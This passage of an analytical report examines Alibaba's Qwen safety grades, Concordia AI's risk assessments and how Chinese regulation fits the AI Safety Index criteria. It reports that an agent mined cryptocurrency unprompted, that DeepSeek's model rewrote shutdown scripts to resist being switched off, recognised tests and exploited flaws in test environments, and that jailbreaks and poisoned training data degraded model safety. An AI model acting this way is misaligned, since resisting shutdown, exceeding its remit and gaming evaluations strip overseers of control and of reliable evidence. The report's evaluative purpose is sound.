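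The description of Qwen's decline in risk doesn't mention loss of control, so the models' improvement on weapons and hacking doesn't show that they improved in every area. Loss of control is the area where the risk index rose most across the industry. It is also the area most closely related to the ROME incident, in which an Alibaba-linked agent mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

Concordia also compared open-weight models with proprietary ones. The most capable models were mostly proprietary. Otherwise, the two groups had similar capability and safety levels, except in biological risk, where open-weight models scored notably lower. This finding describes open-weight models as a group, and individual Qwen models may have done better or worse.

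All of these results are more than a year old. They predate both Qwen 3.5 Max and Qwen4-Max.

### Newer editions and version 2.0

Concordia has updated the platform since then. The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May. Its title in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarises the trend as "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Misuse here means people using a model to cause harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

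That split makes sense. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, and can check fairly easily whether the training worked. It is harder to train a model to be honest when nobody can tell it is lying, or to stay within its instructions during hours of unsupervised work.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The announcement's headline doesn't identify the models, so it doesn't show whether any were Qwen models.

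A severalfold rise is far larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report. Models did become much more capable in those months, and if safeguards for loss of control stagnated, the risk index would rise for the reason in the worked example. But Concordia announced the rise together with a new version of the platform. Harder tests or a different scale could also change the numbers, so a Qwen score from 2025 is comparable with one from version 2.0 only if Concordia calculated both in the same way.

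Readers also can't tell from the trend alone whether Qwen's risk index is above the threshold. The index could fall for a year and still be above it.

### What Concordia reports about company practice

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports survey the whole country. In the 2024 edition, a set of 107 slides published that May, Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them. The report also covers diplomacy, including China's joint statement with France and its signing of the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks.

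This is useful background for readers who assume that nobody in China works on these problems. It is less useful for grading Alibaba, because a country can have a productive research community even if one of its largest developers publishes almost nothing about testing. Concordia released the 2026 edition on 14 July, with an interactive website.

The newsletter follows companies more closely. Its headlines from September and October 2026 mention several steps by Alibaba's Chinese competitors:

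- Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages.
- ByteDance set up a new safety department.
- DeepSeek worked on reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
- Moonshot AI restricted its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks.

None of Concordia AI's headlines between May and October mentioned Alibaba. This is weak evidence that Alibaba lacks safety procedures, since headlines cover what is new and Alibaba may have had such procedures for years.

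Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, the state research institute behind the commitments that Alibaba signed, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, gives more detail on what seem to be the same tests, which CAICT released in July 2025. Nine of the 15 models were Qwen models, four were from Z.ai's GLM family and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two were presumably high risk.

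CAICT anonymised most of its results, but at least five and possibly all nine of the Qwen models must have been medium risk or worse, because only four of the 15 models tested were in the controllable and low-risk categories.

A medium rating may not be alarming in itself, since it was the most common one and depends on how CAICT draws its categories. The anonymity is a bigger problem for customers, because a company choosing between two Qwen coding models can't learn from these results which one did better. The results do show that a Chinese state institute has looked for security problems in Qwen.

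### Yellow lines and red lines

In 2025 Concordia also wrote a framework for managing AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The laboratory then used the framework to assess recent models. The framework covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs outside human control
- strategic deception and scheming
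- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the framework treats as intolerable. They divide models into three zones:

| Zone | What the framework calls for |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
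| Red | Suspending development, deployment or both |

The platform's risk index, by contrast, shows whether one model is riskier than another but doesn't by itself tell a developer what to do.

The laboratory found that all the recent models it assessed were in the green or yellow zones, and none crossed a red line. That is moderately good news about the models as a group, but it doesn't show that any one developer is free of safety problems, because a model in the yellow zone still needs extra protection and open weights make controlled deployment very difficult.

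AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, has since updated the analysis from version F1.0 to F1.5. The researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their tests of cyberattacks. They found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuading and manipulating people, and they also studied agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

They found that models could become dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of the training data was contaminated. A business that adapts an open-weight Qwen model to its own documents could therefore accidentally make the model less honest. Tests of the original model would not reveal this, so the business would need to test its own version too.

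Alibaba, which has no safety framework, could adopt thresholds like the ones in this framework or write its own, and publish what it would do if a Qwen model crossed one.

### The assessment that DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's most detailed recent work on a single Chinese model is about one made by DeepSeek, a competitor of Alibaba. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a payment that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

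Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It did not include a Qwen model, so the results cannot be used to rank Alibaba. They are still relevant to Qwen because they show how much the safety of an open-weight model can depend on who runs it.

Concordia tested DeepSeek's model with and without additional guardrails, which are protections outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, with the largest gain for biological risks.

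There may be a similar gap between Qwen on Alibaba's own service and a downloaded copy, although its size could be quite different.

DeepSeek's model was less capable in all five areas than the best proprietary and open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests. Concordia AI warns that a model with lower dangerous capabilities may still pose as much risk in use if its safeguards are weak.

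On several of Concordia's tests, including the one for shutdown resistance, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so the 40% and 12% figures may not reflect how it would behave in ordinary use. It also tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia checked the logs for this behaviour and disclosed it, which makes the results easier to trust. But Concordia had only black-box access, so it could send the model requests and read the answers but not examine the model's internal workings.

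If "0813" refers to 13 August, Concordia published its assessment more than three months after that version was ready. That is too late to help the public judge a model before release, though the assessment can still inform users.

Even so, a similar assessment, preferably before launch, would fill the gap in Alibaba's record on outside testing without requiring it to publish its internal test results.

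### Concordia's ties to Alibaba's competitors

Concordia describes itself as independent, but it has working relationships with some of the companies it tests. Besides the paid work for DeepSeek, it wrote a framework with Z.ai for managing the risks of open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework lists five contributors from Concordia, three from Z.ai and none from Alibaba.

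Three of the Concordia contributors, Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng, also wrote the DeepSeek assessment. They published the framework and the assessment in November 2026. In the assessment, they compared a paying client's model with one from a company that had just worked with them on the framework.

These ties could lead Concordia to favour its current partners over Alibaba, or to score Alibaba leniently in the hope of working with it later. Its published results don't show an obvious bias of either kind. The 2025 report described the same rise and fall for DeepSeek as for Qwen, and the DeepSeek assessment includes many findings that a client would not welcome. Much of the platform uses public benchmarks, so another team with access to the same Qwen model could rerun many of the tests and compare the results.

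## How reliable the grades are

The AI Safety Index is precise enough to show that Alibaba trails Anthropic and Meta, but not to rank it against Z.ai or xAI. The July 2026 report also contains several factual errors, some in Alibaba's favour, but none looks large enough to change Alibaba's D-.

### Errors in the evidence

The most serious error for Alibaba is that the Future of Life Institute lists an emergency plan for it from a survey Alibaba never answered. The plan almost certainly belongs to Z.ai. In the published survey responses, Z.ai selected the same five measures from preset options, but its row in the sheet on safety incidents has no survey answers. That row is the last on one page and Alibaba's is the first on the next, so someone probably put the text in the wrong row while laying out the table.

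Even if this raised every reviewer's grade for current harms by one step, from a D+ to a C-, it added only about 0.07 to Alibaba's overall score. Without it, Alibaba would score about 0.80, which is still a D- and sixth place. The Institute praises Z.ai's incident response, so at least one reviewer probably matched the answers to the right company.

The published survey has a similar mix-up. One question asks whether a company released the same version of its model that it had tested. The answer listed for OpenAI is about Google's model, Gemini, and is identical to Google DeepMind's, while OpenAI's real answer is missing.

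Some of the test averages are also wrong or inconsistent. Alibaba's average from the Center for AI Safety leaves out one of the six tests, which probably flatters it. Google DeepMind has problems on two other test collections:

- **HELM Safety:** Google DeepMind's five scores average 0.70, but the sheet lists 0.87. That is the average without BBQ, the test for social bias, on which its model got 0.00. A model guessing at random would do better than zero, so the test probably failed to read its answers. Leaving the result out may be reasonable, but the sheet doesn't mention it, and Mistral's very low 0.14 on the same test does count towards its average.
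- **AIR-Bench:** The sheet lists an average of 0.77 for Google DeepMind, but its scores in the four risk areas run from 0.81 to 0.85. No weighting of those four numbers can produce 0.77, so at least one of them is wrong.

There are smaller errors too. The sheet dates a cyberattack on DeepSeek to January 2026 but cites a Reuters article from January 2025. The citation for Alibaba's release of the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 weights leads to a page for the older Qwen 3, and the equivalent citation for Mistral leads to a Google search. The Future of Life Institute's web page describes a grading scale with no pluses or minuses, although Alibaba's grade is a D-.

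These mistakes suggest that the staff updated a very large document in a hurry. The mistakes are easy to find because the Institute publishes its evidence, which many raters don't do.

### The bug bounty that the Institute missed

The Institute found no public bug bounty at Alibaba, but the company has one on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers to report security flaws. The latest terms, from July 2023, offer up to $3,250 for a critical flaw in services related to its online shops. They don't mention AI models, and they exclude Alibaba's open-source projects on GitHub. Researchers can report flaws in those projects to the company's own security centre.

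Alibaba deserves little credit for an ordinary security bounty under an indicator that is mainly about unsafe model behaviour. There is no sign, in English or Chinese, of an Alibaba bounty that covers how Qwen behaves. But the Institute describes xAI's programme in detail, including rewards of up to $20,000, even though that programme also excludes model behaviour. By the same standard, Alibaba's bounty should have had an entry. Some AI companies offer even less. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no established policy for disclosing flaws.

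### Which model did the reviewers grade?

For some companies, the answer depends on the domain or even the indicator:

| Company | Risk assessment | Privacy and watermarking | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.2 | Grok 4.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
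| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |

Companies release models faster than the staff can gather evidence, so some mixing of evidence from different models is hard to avoid. This matters little for judging how Alibaba generally behaves, but more for choosing a model, because the good test results belong to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and the F for risk assessment mostly concerns Qwen 3.5 Max. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

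### How precise the scores are

The Institute publishes no measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. But one of Alibaba's scores reveals something about it.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba 0.55 for safety frameworks. Not every number of reviewers can produce that average. With a panel of eight, it must have come from either:

- six reviewers, with grades adding up to 3.3 (for example three Fs at 0, two Ds at 1.0 and a D+ at 1.3)
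- eight reviewers, with grades adding up to 4.4 (for example three Fs, two D-s at 0.7 and three Ds)

In every possible combination of grades, at least three reviewers gave Alibaba an F and at least one gave it a D or better. The standard deviation, which measures how far the grades spread around their average, is at least about 0.5.

That makes a rough margin of error possible. Suppose six reviewers grade each of the six domains and typically disagree by this much:

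1. The random error in a company's overall score is about 0.5 / √36 = 0.08.
2. The error in the gap between two companies is larger, about 0.08 × √2 = 0.12.
3. By a common rule of thumb, a gap has to be about twice its error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Here that is 0.24.

With only three reviewers per domain, the threshold would be about 0.33. The conclusions about Alibaba's neighbours are the same either way:

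| Company | Score | Gap from Alibaba (0.87) | Probably more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.45 higher | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.01 higher | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.22 lower | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.40 lower | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.54 lower | Yes |

Alibaba's sixth place could therefore easily have been fifth or seventh. The fall in its score from 0.98 to 0.87 is also too small to mean much, especially since the panel had changed.

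This is only an estimate. The disagreement over safety frameworks may not be typical of other domains. If the same people grade every company, a strict reviewer lowers all the grades, so comparisons between companies may be more reliable than the calculation suggests. But adding reviewers doesn't remove mistakes in the sheets, because all the reviewers read the same sheets.

News coverage tends to ignore these margins. In December The Independent reported that Alibaba came "just behind DeepSeek", but their scores differed by only 0.04. The Institute could help by publishing the range of grades for each domain, without naming the reviewers, and by asking each new panel to regrade a few old sheets to show whether the standards had changed.

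### The Institute's own interests

The Future of Life Institute calls the Index impartial, but also wants it to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The two aims can be compatible, since school inspectors also want schools to improve. But a campaigning organisation may find bad grades more useful than good ones. Publishing the evidence and leaving the grading to outsiders are sensible protections against biased grading.

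The two indicators based on the Institute's own projects, its survey and its statement against developing superintelligence, are harder to defend.

If reviewers gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, moving from no credit to full credit on these two indicators would raise that domain's score by 0.8 and the overall score by 0.13. The overall increase is exactly what Alibaba needs for a D and far more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement. Reviewers don't have to use equal weights, so the real effect is unknown.

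The survey at least measures something relevant, because a company that answers it gives the public information. The statement is a weaker test of safety, because a company could test its models carefully and publish everything it found but still think a ban was a bad idea.

The Institute also picks the panel, whose members may share an outlook even if they have no conflicts of interest. David Krueger, for example, started the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur campaigns for regulation. A panel with more skeptics of existential risk might have graded that domain less severely, or objected to giving it a sixth of the score. The Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

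The reviewers have their own views, though, and one told the Institute that the current harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute agrees that its tests and documented incidents miss a lot, including effects on education and the concentration of power, and advises treating test scores as a minimum.

It also says it leaves out some important practices because companies rarely disclose them. One is how well a company protects its model weights from theft, which matters for Qwen 3.5 Max because a thief could remove its safeguards. Another is safety culture, which is hard to document. Alibaba could be unusually good or bad at either without affecting its grade.

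### Do the grades follow what companies do?

Meta's result suggests that the grades respond when a company publishes more. Its score rose from 1.10 in December to 1.32 in July, and it was the only company whose overall letter grade improved. It had published a more detailed safety framework and a long report on its tests of Muse Spark. Its grade rose from a D+ to a C- for safety frameworks and from a D to a D+ for risk assessment. Most companies' risk assessment grades fell in the same edition, so more lenient reviewing is unlikely to explain Meta's rise.

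Meta's other gains are less convincing. Its governance grade rose from a D to a D+, although reviewers criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that bars someone from disparaging it. Its information-sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+, despite what the Institute calls a "weak disclosure record". The reviewers had noticed a change in Meta's attitude towards AI risks after a leadership reshuffle.

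Answering the survey seems to matter less. The table compares the July grades with those that the Future of Life Institute published in December, for two domains that the survey might affect:

| Company | July survey | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Answered | D to F | C- to D |
| xAI | Did not answer, after doing so before | D to F | C to D |
| Alibaba | Did not answer | D+ to D- | D+ to D |

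xAI's grades fell after it stopped answering, but Z.ai answered and its grades fell by about as much.

Z.ai's answers covered several things Alibaba is silent on. It reported a safety team with more than ten technical staff and live monitoring of how employees use its models. It also has a written policy to notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. It said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly. Z.ai still got an F for existential safety and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba.

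That might be the right result, because selecting preset options on a form is easy and the Institute cannot check the answers. But if detailed answers earn so little credit, companies that score badly have less reason to cooperate.

### What could raise Alibaba's grade

Other companies' grades give a rough idea of what Alibaba could gain. The ranges below assume that the Institute rounds letters down, and that nothing else changes:

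| If Alibaba matched | Gain in overall score | New overall score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI on safety frameworks (D) | Up to 0.10 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Meta on safety frameworks (C-) | 0.12–0.22 | 0.99–1.09 |
| Anthropic on safety frameworks (B-) | 0.28–0.38 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Google DeepMind on governance (C-) | 0.12–0.22 | 0.99–1.09 |

Publishing a weak framework like xAI's would leave Alibaba with a D-. One as good as Meta's would probably raise its grade to a D, which requires a score of at least 1.0. Companies therefore gain little in the Index from publishing a weak framework.

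Google DeepMind earned its whistleblowing policy score mainly by describing its rules in the survey. If Alibaba has good internal rules, it could close much of the gap in that score by spending a few hours describing them there. It is less certain how much this would change Alibaba's overall grade, because Google DeepMind's C- also reflects the other governance indicators.

DeepSeek will soon provide a better test, because it has published a safety policy since getting its F for safety frameworks. If the policy is reasonably detailed and the next panel still gives DeepSeek an F, that will be a good reason to doubt that the grades depend on what companies do.

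### Alibaba's response

Alibaba does not appear to have responded publicly to either of its grades. It changed Qwen4-Max's training to reduce dangerous abilities, but nothing connects those changes to the Index.

Alibaba may feel little of the reputational pressure the Institute hopes to create, partly because news coverage often focuses on better-known companies. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for their existential safety grades, but not Alibaba, which also got an F.

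Alibaba could challenge parts of its record by email, since the Institute invites feedback that way. It could easily ask the Institute to add the missing security bounty. It would then also have to point out that the emergency plan in its row belongs to Z.ai, or describe its own.

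## Whether the criteria suit Chinese companies

Alibaba could also object to the criteria. The AI Safety Index rewards companies for publishing long safety documents and signing international pledges, which are mostly American and European practices, while Chinese companies answer mainly to their government. The objection is partly right, but correcting for it would probably raise Alibaba's D- to a D at most.

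### The case against the criteria

AI companies must meet many requirements under Chinese law before a launch. The main ones, according to a briefing the Future of Life Institute wrote for its reviewers, are to register their algorithms, assess the service's security, label AI-generated content, record where training data came from and make models refuse certain requests. Violations can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, loss of a licence or prison.

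The security assessments go to regulators and outside reviewers can't read them, so a thorough Chinese company could look much like a careless one. A company that could lose its licence for breaking the law also has less reason to spend time on voluntary promises to outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged this problem. In July 2025 it failed both of the Chinese companies it graded, but cautioned that it had scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and information sharing, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. This caveat appears in the Institute's *AI安全指数*, a copy of the findings on a Chinese website. In the 2026 briefing, the Institute wrote that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China "may at least in part reflect differences in regulatory expectations".

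American law makes the comparison more lopsided. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks. An American company can therefore earn credit in the Index for a document it had to publish, while a Chinese company's compulsory assessment goes to a regulator and isn't published.

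Publishing may also be riskier for Alibaba than for an American company. If it reported that a Qwen model was good at cyberattacks, the American officials who already accuse it of helping the Chinese military could use the report against it. But American companies can face this kind of pressure too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model, citing national security.

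The claim that voluntary pledges don't suit China is weaker. In a January commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described Chinese companies' safety promises as converging with Western ones. Alibaba has signed the CAICT commitments, so it evidently sees some value in a public pledge.

### What reviewers learn about Chinese law

The briefing takes up about two pages and divides Chinese rules into five kinds:

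| Kind of rule | Legally binding? | Why companies follow it |
|---|---|---|
| National laws and regulations | Yes | Fines, suspension, loss of a licence, lawsuits and criminal charges |
| Local regulations | Yes, but they mostly promote the industry | Companies can lose subsidies, tax breaks and access to computing power |
| Voluntary technical standards | No | Regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed binding rules |
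| Draft rules and standards | No | They show what future rules may require |
| Policy guidance | No | It affects who gets subsidies, pilot projects and government contracts |

A reviewer who knows only American or European law could easily misread the third row. For example, the standard GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, but it explains how to carry out the security assessment that binding rules require. A company that ignores it risks failing the assessment.

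The Future of Life Institute also puts notes on Chinese rules in the grading sheets for individual domains, but it doesn't tell reviewers how much credit to give for following those rules. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow government drafts and standards that aren't yet in force, which are common in China. Two reviewers could therefore read the same note and give Alibaba different grades.

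The notes have at least one gap. Local regulations in Shenzhen and Shanghai require checks on high-risk AI, but the Institute points out that they don't apply to Alibaba, which is in Zhejiang province. The Institute also lists "comparable rules" in Hangzhou, the Zhejiang city where Alibaba is based, but doesn't explain them in its notes on risk assessment and safety frameworks. The gap is probably minor because local rules create few new prohibitions.

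The panel also includes Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing who chairs a technical committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. He is well placed to notice when a grading sheet misrepresents Chinese practice. His influence on the grades is limited, though, because he is one of seven reviewers and may not have graded every domain. If six people grade a domain and he gives Alibaba a full grade higher than he otherwise would have, its overall score rises by only about 0.03.

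### Where Chinese law earns credit

Watermarking is the clearest case. The Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai as marking both text and images because a 2025 national standard requires them to. The entry gives no evidence of what each company actually does. It lists no watermarking at Anthropic or xAI and describes the specific technology Google DeepMind uses.

This may be too generous. The standard requires a visible label where content could mislead people, and data inside the file that identifies it as AI-generated, but a hidden mark in the content itself is optional. OpenAI also adds identifying data to its image files, but the Institute recorded this as "No watermarking" and noted that the data can be removed. The cases differ because Chinese services must also add visible labels, but Alibaba got the more favourable entry.

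According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official at China's internet regulator has defended the labelling system as a practical compromise. The official said platforms could choose methods that suited their technical capacity and weren't required to detect unlabelled content. The official also said major platforms had moved quickly to comply, though regulators have an interest in saying so. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* is more sceptical, and compares what the rules require of regulators, AI providers, platforms and users with what each has actually done.

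The Institute treated privacy differently. Its notes describe Chinese rules against collecting unnecessary personal data, but Alibaba's entry is about the company's own privacy policy, which gives users no way to opt out of training. This approach seems better because readers can see both what the law requires and what the company does.

Alibaba's entry for incident reporting only describes Chinese law. Alibaba received no credit for Chinese law in risk assessment, where it got an F.

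### One set of advice for three companies

The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai the same three recommendations, word for word. It told each company that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Mistral also has no safety framework, but it received different recommendations, including one to improve its poor test results.

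Chinese law can't explain much of the difference between the three Chinese companies, because it applies to all of them. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Alibaba 0.87. The Institute counted four papers by Alibaba on reducing extreme risks, published between 2024 and 2026, and none by DeepSeek or Z.ai. Anthropic had 46, but xAI and Mistral also had none. The advice that Alibaba "move beyond passive deference to regulation toward proactive safety research" doesn't account for the research it has already published.

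This suggests that the staff who wrote the recommendations paid less attention to differences between Chinese companies than to differences between Western ones. It doesn't show that reviewers graded the three Chinese companies as a group, since the companies' grades differ in several domains.

### What the filings probably don't contain

The best reply to the objection is that, according to its own notes, the Future of Life Institute had found no binding national rule in China as of June 2026 that explicitly covered the most severe risks from advanced AI or set out how to assess them. The closest thing was a Shanghai draft of a standard that would only be recommended. The draft lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons as possible dangers, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks.

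Alibaba's filings could therefore be complete without addressing whether Qwen would help someone make a weapon. The company may have gone further than the law requires, but there is no reason to assume it has.

*A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* summarises work by Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy. He identifies three main purposes of China's AI rules: serving the Communist Party's aims of information control and stability, dealing with AI's social and economic effects, and helping China lead the industry. Some of these rules protect people, such as workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms. But an assessment written for these purposes may be mostly about content that the government forbids.

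The rules also leave out many situations that matter to Qwen's users. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, covers services offered to the public in China but not research and development, so it would not have applied to the training runs in which the ROME agent started mining cryptocurrency. It also would not protect a German company that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own computers.

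Chinese law doesn't generally forbid companies from publishing safety results, as shown by the 31 models with published results in a SemiAnalysis review reported by China Economic Review. MiniMax and DeepSeek, which have recently been more open about severe risks, operate under the same national laws as Alibaba.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Chinese law doesn't push companies to publish the documents that reviewers want, so a Chinese company still gets less help from the law in earning a good grade. That may partly excuse Alibaba, but someone deciding whether to use Qwen needs the test results regardless of why they're missing.

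### Changes since June 2026

Chinese regulators have paid more attention to severe risks since the Institute stopped collecting evidence. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Concordia AI also covered version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a national policy document, that month, and new export controls on AI and draft AI laws written by experts in October.

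None of these headlines is about a binding duty to test models for severe risks. The framework's previous version was guidance that companies could legally ignore, and a draft law written by experts has no legal force. But the headlines suggest that the government is becoming more interested, so the Institute's summary may soon be out of date.

China tends to regulate one technology or use at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. It lists AI agents, companion services and content labelling among the subjects of rules that China introduced or put into effect in 2026. It also says that the authorities have shifted from writing rules to active supervision. The Institute's July briefing mentions the rules on companion services, but none on agents. Rules on agents could be relevant to Alibaba's record on loss of control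 if they require companies to test for it.

### Sorting the 37 indicators

The table sorts the indicators by how fairly they apply to a company in China:

| Domain | Any company can meet | Tied to a foreign scheme | Chinese law partly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 7 | 0 | 2 (watermarking, user privacy) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
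| Governance and accountability | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 6 | 3 (G7, EU and Seoul) | 1 (incident reporting) |
| **Total** | **31** | **3** | **3** |

The three foreign schemes differ in how open they are to Alibaba. The G7 indicator is the hardest to justify including, because China isn't in the G7. It's odd to expect a company outside Europe to sign the EU code, but four American companies have signed at least part of it. Z.ai, another Chinese company, has signed the Seoul commitments, so being Chinese didn't prevent Alibaba from signing them.

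Some of the 31 indicators in the first column are still harder for a Chinese company:

- **Outside testing:** OpenAI's testers include American and British government institutes, which Alibaba would probably find difficult to work with. It could hire Concordia AI instead, as DeepSeek did.
- **Whistleblowing:** The Institute says China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, while California law requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Alibaba could still publish its own rules, although employees might trust them less without a law behind them.
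- **Public statements:** An executive in China may have more to lose by criticising a proposed law or warning that AI could escape control. But Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.
- **Support for outside researchers:** One of the Institute's examples is mentoring in MATS, a Western training programme for safety researchers. Alibaba could set up its own fellowship.

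A Chinese voluntary standard on risk management also overlaps with three of the four safety-framework indicators. It covers identifying risks, treating them and deciding who is responsible. Alibaba could use the standard to write a framework, but if it only followed the standard privately, the public would have no framework to read.

### How much foreign schemes count

The grades for information sharing are a rough test of whether joining foreign schemes helps a company. The table shows the five lowest-scoring companies in the July Index.

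| Company | EU code | Seoul commitments | The Institute's survey | Superintelligence statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | No public stance | Signed | Answered | Chief executive signed | D |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Signed | No answer | No signatures | D |
| Alibaba | No public stance | Not signed | No answer | No signatures | D |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No answer | No signatures | D- |
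| DeepSeek | No public stance | Not signed | No answer | No signatures | D- |

Alibaba signed no safety commitments but got the same grade as Z.ai and xAI, and a better one than Mistral. The companies also differ in other ways. For example, xAI publishes its system prompts, and Mistral's leaders dismiss extreme risks. Still, the reviewers don't seem to have given much credit for signatures alone.

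It is also possible to estimate what Alibaba would gain if the Institute dropped the G7, EU and Seoul indicators. Suppose that reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally and gave Alibaba nothing for these three:

1. Alibaba's D means a domain score between 1.0 and 1.3, if the Institute rounds letters down.
2. Averaging over seven indicators instead of ten raises that to between 1.43 and 1.86.
3. The domain is a sixth of the overall score, so the total rises by 0.07–0.09, from 0.87 to about 0.95.

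Alibaba would still have a D-.

### Changing whole domains

Someone who thinks the problem goes beyond those three indicators could distrust everything under governance and information sharing, the two domains that depend most on a company's openness. The table shows how different corrections would change Alibaba's score in July:

| Change | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | D- |
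| Raise both domains to the lowest C (2.0) | 1.15–1.25 | D |
| Raise both domains to an A (4.0) | 1.82–1.92 | C- |
| Leave both domains out | 0.73–0.88 | D- |

The ranges exist because letter grades are rounded. For example, Alibaba's D- for governance could be as low as 0.7 and its D for information sharing as low as 1.0. Raising both to 2.0 would then add (1.3 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.38, which gives the maximum of 1.25. Cs near the top of their range in both domains could be just enough to bring Alibaba to a D+. Even two As would leave it below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

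Leaving out the two domains that look least fair to a Chinese company barely helps Alibaba and could lower its score, because its worst grades are in risk assessment and existential safety. The effect was clearer in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute gave it a D+ in both domains. Without them, its score that month would have fallen from 0.98 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The upper limit assumes that both grades were the lowest possible D+ (1.3). The lower limit assumes a zero in existential safety. The published scores for the other three remaining domains add up to 2.98, so the four would average 2.98 / 4 = 0.75.

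The ranking would hardly change either. These are the July scores of Alibaba and its neighbours without the two domains:

| Company | Published score | Score without the two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.13–1.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.82–1.07 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.73–0.88 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.48–0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.07–0.32 |

Alibaba would still be behind Meta and ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. It might pass Z.ai, but the two were practically tied already.

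A defender of Alibaba might argue that its regulatory filings also deserve credit under risk assessment. If reviewers restored its December score of 1.00 in that category, its overall score would be between 0.92 and 1.04, which would be either a D- or a D.

### Fairer designs

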